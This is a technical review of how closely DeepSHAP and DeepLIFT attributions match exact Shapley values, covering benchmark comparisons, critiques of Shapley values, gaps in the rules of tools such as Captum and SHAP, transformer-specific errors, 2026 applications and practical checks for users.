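The DNA task repeats the simulated experiment of Shrikumar and colleagues, who had recommended Rescale for the convolutional layers and RevealCancel for the dense layer based on which patterns the attributions recovered. In the new test, this combination also came closest to the Shapley values among the backpropagation methods. This is some evidence that the choice of rule affects how closely the attributions match Shapley values, as well as which patterns they recover.

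The team had an interest in DASP's success, but the three networks were ordinary ones, not designed around an explanation method. This comparison is therefore the most relevant for someone with an existing network. The results are plotted as curves, so they are better for ranking the methods than for determining Rescale's exact error.

### Errors on networks built by competitors

Wang and colleagues give figures for DeepSHAP, but they measured these on their own ShapNets. To measure error, they divide the average absolute error per feature by the sum of the Shapley values, which equals the change in output by the efficiency property. For the worked network, Rescale's error by this measure would be 0.25/0.75 = 0.33.

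The table gives the average error on trained ShapNets:

| Data | ShapNet | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 coalitions | KernelSHAP, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 16 features | Deep | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Synthetic, 16 features | Shallow | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| Yeast proteins, 8 features | Deep | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Yeast proteins, 8 features | Shallow | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Breast cancer, 30 features | Deep | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
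| Breast cancer, 30 features | Shallow | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

KernelSHAP with only 77 coalitions was more accurate than DeepSHAP in every row. Its error was about a third of DeepSHAP's on the breast-cancer data and 20 to 40 times smaller on the yeast data. KernelSHAP's default setting uses more than 2,000 coalitions, enough to cover all 256 coalitions of the eight yeast features and so give exact values.

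The synthetic rows exaggerate the difference. The target there is a sum of squares plus the product of 16 numbers, each between -0.5 and 0.5. That product is at most 0.000015, so the function is almost a sum of separate effects, the form that KernelSHAP's regression fits. The error measure also becomes very large when the output hardly changes. This probably explains an odd result on untrained Deep ShapNets, where KernelSHAP's average error was 1,420 with 77 coalitions and 213,000 with the default number.

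For the breast-cancer data, the "true" values are KernelSHAP estimates from 65,536 coalitions. These estimates should be accurate enough to distinguish errors of this size.

The DeepSHAP software may also not have worked properly on these networks. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the team erased pixels to turn one digit into another and compared ShapNet's attributions with those of other methods. DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule and all methods used the same reference, so DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP should have given the same attributions. Yet for turning a 9 into a 1, the t-score for ShapNet's advantage, a measure of its consistency, was 28.7 over DeepLIFT and 118.7 over DeepSHAP. The two programs must have treated some operation differently. ShapNet modules arrange operations in unusual ways, and the SHAP library may have lacked a rule for one of them. Some of the error in the table could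 therefore come from the software rather than the Rescale rule.

The HarsanyiNet paper also tested DeepSHAP on its own networks, which had 8 to 12 input features, and compared the results with exact Shapley values computed by enumeration. DeepSHAP's root-mean-square error was 0.70 on census data, 1.31 on yeast data and 0.76 on television news data. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values, had errors of 0.27, 0.47 and 0.53 on the same three datasets. The sampling methods became fairly accurate after thousands of runs. These errors are in the units of the network's output, so they cannot be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' figures.

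HarsanyiNets are probably a hard case for DeepSHAP. Their AND units drop to zero as soon as one input is missing, and Rescale can only represent this sudden change by spreading it in proportion to the inputs' contributions.

The same designers ran another test on images, using 12 foreground positions as the variables and keeping all the others fixed, which left 4,096 coalitions to enumerate. Deep ShapNets' own attributions had errors of 0.89 on handwritten digits and 0.41 on CIFAR-10 photographs. In a Deep ShapNet, each layer's Shapley values become the next layer's inputs, so values that are exact for every module can still be far from exact for the whole network. The published table for this test covers HarsanyiNets and ShapNets but not DeepSHAP.

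### Exact values for ordinary networks with up to 25 features

Verified SHAP lets researchers test estimators on networks that are too large for enumeration and have no special design. Boetius and colleagues trained fully connected networks on public tabular datasets and used 100 references. They obtained exact values for up to 25 features, or 2^25 coalitions. Enumeration was faster for smaller problems, taking 9 seconds with 20 features, compared with 20 seconds for Verified SHAP.

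They then ran KernelSHAP and TreeMSR with the largest samples that fitted in GPU memory. They repeated each estimate 100 times to see how much it varied, so the table divides the estimators' times by 100 to give the time for a single run:

| Dataset | Features | Verified SHAP, exact | KernelSHAP, one run | TreeMSR, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 25 s | 3.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 133 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
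| Automobile | 25 | 316 s | 3.5 s | 3.4 s |

A single sampling estimate is clearly faster than Verified SHAP's exact calculation. But the error can't be estimated from one run, so Boetius and colleagues compare Verified SHAP with all 100 repetitions. Verified SHAP was faster than the 100 repetitions on the mushroom and automobile data. This comparison is fair for someone who needs a reliable error bar, though far fewer repetitions would often be enough for a rough one. Neither estimator reached Verified SHAP's accuracy within the available memory.

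Users can also stop Verified SHAP early and keep guaranteed bounds. On sonar data with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, but it did not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. The width of the first bounds predicts quite well how long the rest will take, so users can tell early if a run is likely to take too long.

In another test, which used the dataset mean as the only reference, LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, and LinearMSR did about as well as LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR was excellent on some datasets and poor on others.

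The introduction lists DeepSHAP among the existing estimators, but neither the main tests nor the appendix include it. The omission matters because these networks are what a fair test would need, and running DeepSHAP on them would add little work once the exact values are available. The mushroom network has one hidden layer of eight ReLU units and a linear output, so the chain rule adds no error there, and any difference between DeepSHAP's values and the exact ones would come from the rule for single units. The automobile network has two hidden layers, so it would show both kinds of error.

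### Measured speed and ablation scores

Chen and colleagues report that their version of DeepSHAP was an order of magnitude faster than sampling methods such as KernelSHAP and IME, and gave equally salient explanations. They acknowledge that their method is biased and present this as a trade-off for its speed.

In Wang and colleagues' CPU timings for models with 16 features, KernelSHAP with its default of 2,080 coalitions took 9 to 17 times as long as DeepSHAP. Based on the number of forward passes alone, it would be expected to take several hundred times as long for a single reference. The measured gap is smaller probably because a processor handles a large batch of rows efficiently, while DeepSHAP spends much of its time setting up the modified backward pass.

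With 77 coalitions, KernelSHAP took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as DeepSHAP. If KernelSHAP's accuracy on ShapNets carries over to other small tabular models, there is little reason to accept DeepSHAP's bias for a model with 16 features and one reference. DeepSHAP's speed advantage is much larger for images, where sampling needs many more runs.

Chen and colleagues judged the attributions partly by ablation tests, like the one they ran for older men. Such a test may hide the features with the largest positive attributions first, in which case a faster fall in the output indicates better attributions.

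The ablation score depends only on the order of the features, so it doesn't measure how far the attributions are from the Shapley values. In the worked network, the exact values, Rescale and RevealCancel all put x1 first, so all three get the same score.

An ablation test can even prefer the wrong order. Take a game with three features and these outputs:

| Coalition | Output |
|---|---|
| none, {2}, {3} or {1, 3} | 0 |
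| {2, 3} | 0.5 |
| {1}, {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

The Shapley values are 0.67, 0.42 and −0.08. Hiding features in that order lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0. If a method wrongly ranked feature 2 above feature 1, the test would hide feature 2 first and the output would fall to 0 at once. That method would score better despite being less accurate, because the test uses only the coalitions along one path from the full input to the empty one, while a Shapley value averages over all coalitions.

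Similar ablation scores show that DeepSHAP found roughly the same important features as the sampling methods. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know which features matter most, but anyone who reports the sizes of the attributions needs evidence of how accurate those sizes are.

### Combining gradients with sampling

A fast biased estimate could in principle make an unbiased one less noisy through the standard technique of a control variate. The program picks a second game g that resembles v and has known Shapley values, estimates the Shapley values of v − g by sampling, and adds the known values of g. The result is unbiased even if g is a poor match for v, and it gets less noisy as the match improves.

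DeepSHAP's attributions R₁, …, R_n seem to give us such a game. Let g(S) be the sum of R_i over the features i in S. The Shapley value of feature i in g is then exactly R_i.

But this choice does not help permutation sampling. Feature i adds R_i to g in every order, so the program would subtract a constant from every sample and then add the same constant back. It does not help KernelSHAP either, because KernelSHAP's regression already fits any sum of separate effects perfectly. It can help MSR, which uses whole outputs instead of differences, but LinearMSR already removes separate effects by fitting them to the sampled outputs.

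To help the other methods, g has to include interactions. One source is a second-order Taylor expansion, a quadratic approximation of the network near the input. The second derivatives give the pairwise interactions, and the Shapley values are easy to compute because they split each interaction equally between its two features. This can work for networks with smooth activations, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist and the expansion has no interactions. TreeMSR avoids this problem by learning the interactions from sampled outputs instead of gradients.

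Gradients also help in the exact calculation. When Verified SHAP splits a group of coalitions, it bounds how strongly each feature can affect the marginal contribution and splits on the feature with the largest bound. Boetius and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the feature, with a 400-second limit. Only the gradient-based method reached bounds within 10% of the output on the datasets with 27 and 60 features.

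### Is the Shapley value the right target?

All these comparisons treat the exact Shapley value as the correct answer, but some researchers object that it can mislead even when computed perfectly.

In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) compare Shapley values with logical explanations. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature irrelevant if no minimal sufficient set contains it, and they show that irrelevant features can still have nonzero Shapley values.

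For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x1 is 1 or x2 is 0, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1 and fixing x2 doesn't, so x1 is a complete explanation by itself and x2 is irrelevant. With all four possible inputs as the background set, the average output is 0.75 with no features fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 0.5 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for x1 and −0.125 for x2, which is nonzero even though x2 is irrelevant.

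One reply is that −0.125 is correct but measures something different from the logical explanation. Setting x2 to 1 lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5 when x1 is unknown, and the Shapley value counts this effect. Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula but apply it to a different game, in which v(S) is 1 when S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are then 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, as the logical explanation suggests. The backward passes described here would not compute these values, because they approximate Shapley values for the ordinary game.

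Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, attributions from methods that satisfy efficiency and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves when its input changes.

Efficiency can make attributions misleading, even in a network with one feature. Let y = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5), with input 1 and reference 0. The output rises from 0 to 0.5, so efficiency forces an attribution of 0.5. But the slope near x = 1 is −1, so a user who relied on the positive attribution and increased x to raise the output would lower it instead.

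The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the attribution about other changes, but it does not make the attribution wrong as a comparison with the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question about a change by running the model on changed inputs, which is often simple and more reliable. Boetius and colleagues don't defend the axioms behind Shapley values against such criticisms, and argue only that such a widely used method should have a way to compute its values exactly.

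## Which networks and software can use it today?

DeepSHAP software needs a rule for every nonlinear operation in the network it explains. Current tools have the rules for most convolutional and fully connected networks. Recurrent networks and transformers are more likely to contain an operation that has no rule, and some tools then return attributions anyway, without warning the user.

### What each tool accepts

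SHAP's DeepExplainer takes TensorFlow and PyTorch models. For PyTorch, it works through the network's modules, so it works when every operation belongs to a module but misses direct function calls. In the pull request that proposed this design, gabrieltseng explained that it doesn't use PyTorch's own backward graph because PyTorch functions written in C++ no longer expose their saved inputs.

The same library's GradientExplainer estimates expected gradients, which need only ordinary derivatives, so missing rules don't affect it.

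Captum's DeepLiftShap works with PyTorch models and implements only the Rescale rule. RevealCancel is planned for a later release, according to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page. The mid-2026 code covers eight activation modules, max pooling and softmax, along with direct calls to many functions, including exponentials, squares, products, quotients and matrix products. It does not cover logarithms, square roots or SiLU, the activation function in EfficientNet.

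Captum also raises an error if a network uses the same activation module twice, as in a loop that applies one ReLU module at every step. Captum stores each module's input and output on the module itself, so the second use overwrites the values from the first. Users can avoid the error by creating a separate module for each use, or by calling the activation function directly, because each direct call saves its own values. Captum can't access the activations inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU layers, two common recurrent designs, so users have to build their own versions.

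Captum's rules for direct function calls also require a network to keep the batch dimension first. Captum stacks inputs and references along that dimension, and the rules later split the first dimension in half to separate them. They check only that its size is even. If a network rearranges its data so that time comes first, a sequence of 100 steps passes the check, and the code compares the first 50 steps with the last 50 instead of inputs with references. With 101 steps, it uses the ordinary gradient.

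ONNXExplainer, by Zhao and colleagues, has rules for more than 25 of the hundreds of operators in a typical framework, and includes both Rescale and RevealCancel. It saves the network and its explanation graph in one file, which a server can run without PyTorch or TensorFlow.

### When an operation has no rule

Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* states that the library overrides gradients only for a small set of nonlinearities and that others need separate support. An operation without a rule keeps its ordinary derivative. If the outer ReLU in the worked network had no rule, a tool that takes derivatives at the input would return attributions of 2 and −1, the same as gradient times input. A tool that takes them at the reference, where that ReLU is off, would return 0 and 0. The attributions should sum to the change in output, which is 0.75. The efficiency residual, their actual sum minus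 that change, would be 0.25 in the first case and −0.75 in the second.

In genomics, for example, researchers often use DeepLIFT with shuffled copies of the input DNA sequence as references. The shuffle preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to.

The tangermeme tutorial computes attributions for BPNet, a convolutional network that takes 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how strongly the protein GATA2 binds and where. With 20 shuffled references, the residuals for binding strength were below one millionth in size. For where GATA2 binds, the network outputs 1,000 scores, one per position. To get a single number to explain, the tutorial multiplies each score by its softmax probability and adds the products. The software had no rule for this step, and the residuals rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. Registering a rule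 brought them back below one millionth.

The missing rule also changed the biological conclusion. A shortened, weaker version of the GATA2 motif stood out in the faulty attributions and disappeared from the corrected ones. The network's predicted binding profile for that sequence was nearly flat, which supports the corrected attributions.

tangermeme warns about large residuals automatically. The older version of Captum in the tutorial returned the same faulty attributions without a warning, and the only fix its author found was to edit an internal table of supported operations. The mid-2026 code has rules for softmax and for products, so it may handle this network, but Captum still reports residuals only on request.

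Even the corrected attributions may be divided wrongly. The rule registered in the tutorial attributes each product's change to the score at the same position. But softmax makes every product depend on all 1,000 scores, so some of that change comes from other positions.

### Why transformers are hard

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token (a word or part of a word): a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. Both the dot product and the weighted sum multiply quantities that each depend on the input, whereas a linear layer multiplies the input by fixed weights.

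| Operation in a transformer | Rule in Captum |
|---|---|
| GELU activation | Rescale |
| Matrix product of two input-dependent factors | two-player product rule |
| Softmax | attributes changes position by position |
| Attention as a single fused function | none |
| Layer normalisation | none |

The product rule gives exact Shapley values for one product, but applying it twice, as attention requires, can give wrong ones. Suppose there is no softmax and the query, key and value are single numbers that each rise from 0 to 1. The output q·k·v also rises from 0 to 1, and by symmetry each factor's Shapley value is 1/3. Applying the rule twice instead gives 1/2 to the value and 1/4 each to the query and the key.

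Raising one score in a softmax lowers the weights of all the others. If two scores are both 0 at the reference and the first rises to 1.1, the second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The first score caused the whole fall, so its Shapley value for the second weight is −0.25, but Captum's code attributes 0 to both scores. For a softmax module, the code attributes the change in each weight to the score at the same position, and the second score didn't change. For a direct softmax call, it splits the function into steps but still attributes changes position by position when it subtracts the largest score. This error can occur in the first attention layer whenever two tokens are the same in the input and the reference but other tokens differ.

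Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, so each result depends on all the values. (Batch normalisation in a trained network uses stored constants, which makes it linear.) With two values, the larger always becomes close to 1 and the smaller close to −1. If the values go from (1, 3) at the reference to (3, 1), the first result rises from −1 to 1. But its derivatives are almost zero at both points, so the ordinary gradient assigns almost none of this change to the inputs.

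A user can avoid this by writing layer normalisation out as separate steps, since Captum has rules for squares, reciprocal square roots and products. In the example, these rules give each value an attribution of 1, which is also its exact Shapley value. If the network uses the fused function for attention, that must be written out as separate steps too.

AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It propagates shares of the output instead of shares of the output's change from a reference. At a product, it gives each of the two factors half, which is the Shapley split if both have a reference of zero. It uses a linear approximation for softmax and treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, so it matches Shapley values only for single products. For q·k·v, it gives q, k and v shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as the product rule does.

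### Three uses from 2026

Šarčević and Frid used DeepLiftShap, with 40 references in each fold, on networks that detect depression from brain recordings. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, and the networks classified 91% of them correctly. Each input was a two-second window from 19 electrodes, with 400 time points. DeepLiftShap's attributions varied from fold to fold about as much as those of the four other methods they tested.

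However, DeepSHAP ranked the electrodes differently from the other methods. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (a method based on a late layer's activations) and permutation importance gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, but DeepSHAP's correlations with them were only 0.36 to 0.44. Šarčević and Frid attribute the difference to the methods' assumptions. It could also come from the references, because DeepSHAP used real recordings while the occlusion test, for instance, used zeros. Šarčević and Frid varied the reference for integrated gradients but not for DeepSHAP, and they reported no efficiency residuals, so the study can't show whether DeepSHAP's ranking reflects approximation error or comparison with a different reference.

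In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP to find faulty neurons. One task was to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small patch of pixels that makes a classifier choose the attacker's class. They treated the activations in a layer as the features and computed attributions for the same image, containing the trigger, in a clean network and the attacked one. They suspected the neurons whose attributions differed most and used a search algorithm to adjust those neurons' weights.

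To test the ranking, the team repaired the top-ranked neurons, randomly chosen ones and the bottom-ranked ones. The table shows how far each repair reduced the fault:

| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial images (altered to fool the network) | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness in an income model | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

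This is good evidence that the ranking is useful, but not that the attributions are close to Shapley values, since a ranking by ordinary gradients might have found the same neurons. Sun and colleagues report neither a sum check nor the size of the background set. The backdoor method also needs a clean copy of the network, which the victim of a real attack may not have.

In *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026), García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues applied DeepExplainer to networks that use measurements of two or three quantum bits to classify how the bits are entangled. They ran it repeatedly with new background sets, averaged the results, and repeated the procedure for independently trained networks. They also included a constant input, which carries no information and so should have an attribution of zero.

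Even after this averaging, the rankings for two-bit pure states (the simplest kind) varied greatly between networks. One measurement was the third most important of 15 in one network and the least important in another. García-Velo and colleagues explain this by redundancy among the measurements, which lets different networks rely on different ones. They then trained new networks on fewer inputs. In theory, three particular measurements are enough for two bits, but the attributions didn't distinguish them from the others. For three bits, removing measurements at random worked nearly as well as following the ranking.

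Retraining tests whether a measurement carries information about the answer, not whether the original network used that measurement. Computing exact Shapley values for the two-bit networks would take only 32,768 runs per reference. Comparing these with DeepExplainer's values would separate DeepExplainer's errors from real differences between the networks.

### Checks a user can run

The first check is the efficiency residual for each reference separately, since positive and negative errors can cancel in the average. SHAP runs its sum check by default. A user can turn this check off to get past an error, but the attributions may then be wrong. Captum returns a residual for every pair of input and reference when `return_convergence_delta=True`.

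The residual is meaningful only if it is computed before any further processing. Genomics tools often adjust the multipliers because each position in a sequence can hold only one letter. In tangermeme's tutorial, Captum gave residuals of −2.3 to −3.8 for correct attributions because it computed the residuals after this adjustment.

Rounding also leaves a small residual. In the tutorial it was below 10⁻⁶ on a CPU and below 10⁻⁴ on a GPU, and using 64-bit numbers reduced both to below 10⁻¹⁵. By the tutorial's rule of thumb, residuals regularly above 0.01 indicate a missing rule, while rounding usually leaves 0.001 or less. These figures apply to outputs similar in size to the tutorial's.

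Using 64-bit numbers can also correct rounding errors that the residual doesn't reveal. Captum divides by a unit's input difference unless that difference is below 10⁻¹⁰, while tangermeme's limit is 10⁻⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a difference that should be zero can exceed Captum's limit. For a sigmoid with an input near 1, the multiplier could then be 0 or 0.5 instead of 0.197. If two features' changes cancel at that unit, both attributions are wrong but their sum is still correct. Captum's DeepLift lets users raise the limit, but DeepLiftShap doesn't.

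The second check, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is to repeat the explanation with a newly drawn background set. Both the sizes and the order of the attributions should stay about the same. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a more general stability score, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and explanations after small changes. The changes can be noise in the input, duplicated features, a retrained model or a shift in the data. Stability does not imply accuracy, because a method that always gave every feature zero would score a perfect 1.

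The third check compares the attributions with exact Shapley values on a few features. The user replaces all but 12 of a reference's values with those of the explained input. The features that now match the input get zero from both DeepLIFT and the exact calculation, and enumerating the subsets of the other 12 takes 4,096 network runs. Captum users need DeepLift for this, because DeepLiftShap rejects a single reference. The check can underestimate the error for the original reference, since changing fewer features usually switches fewer units. Repeating it with different groups of features makes finding large errors more likely.
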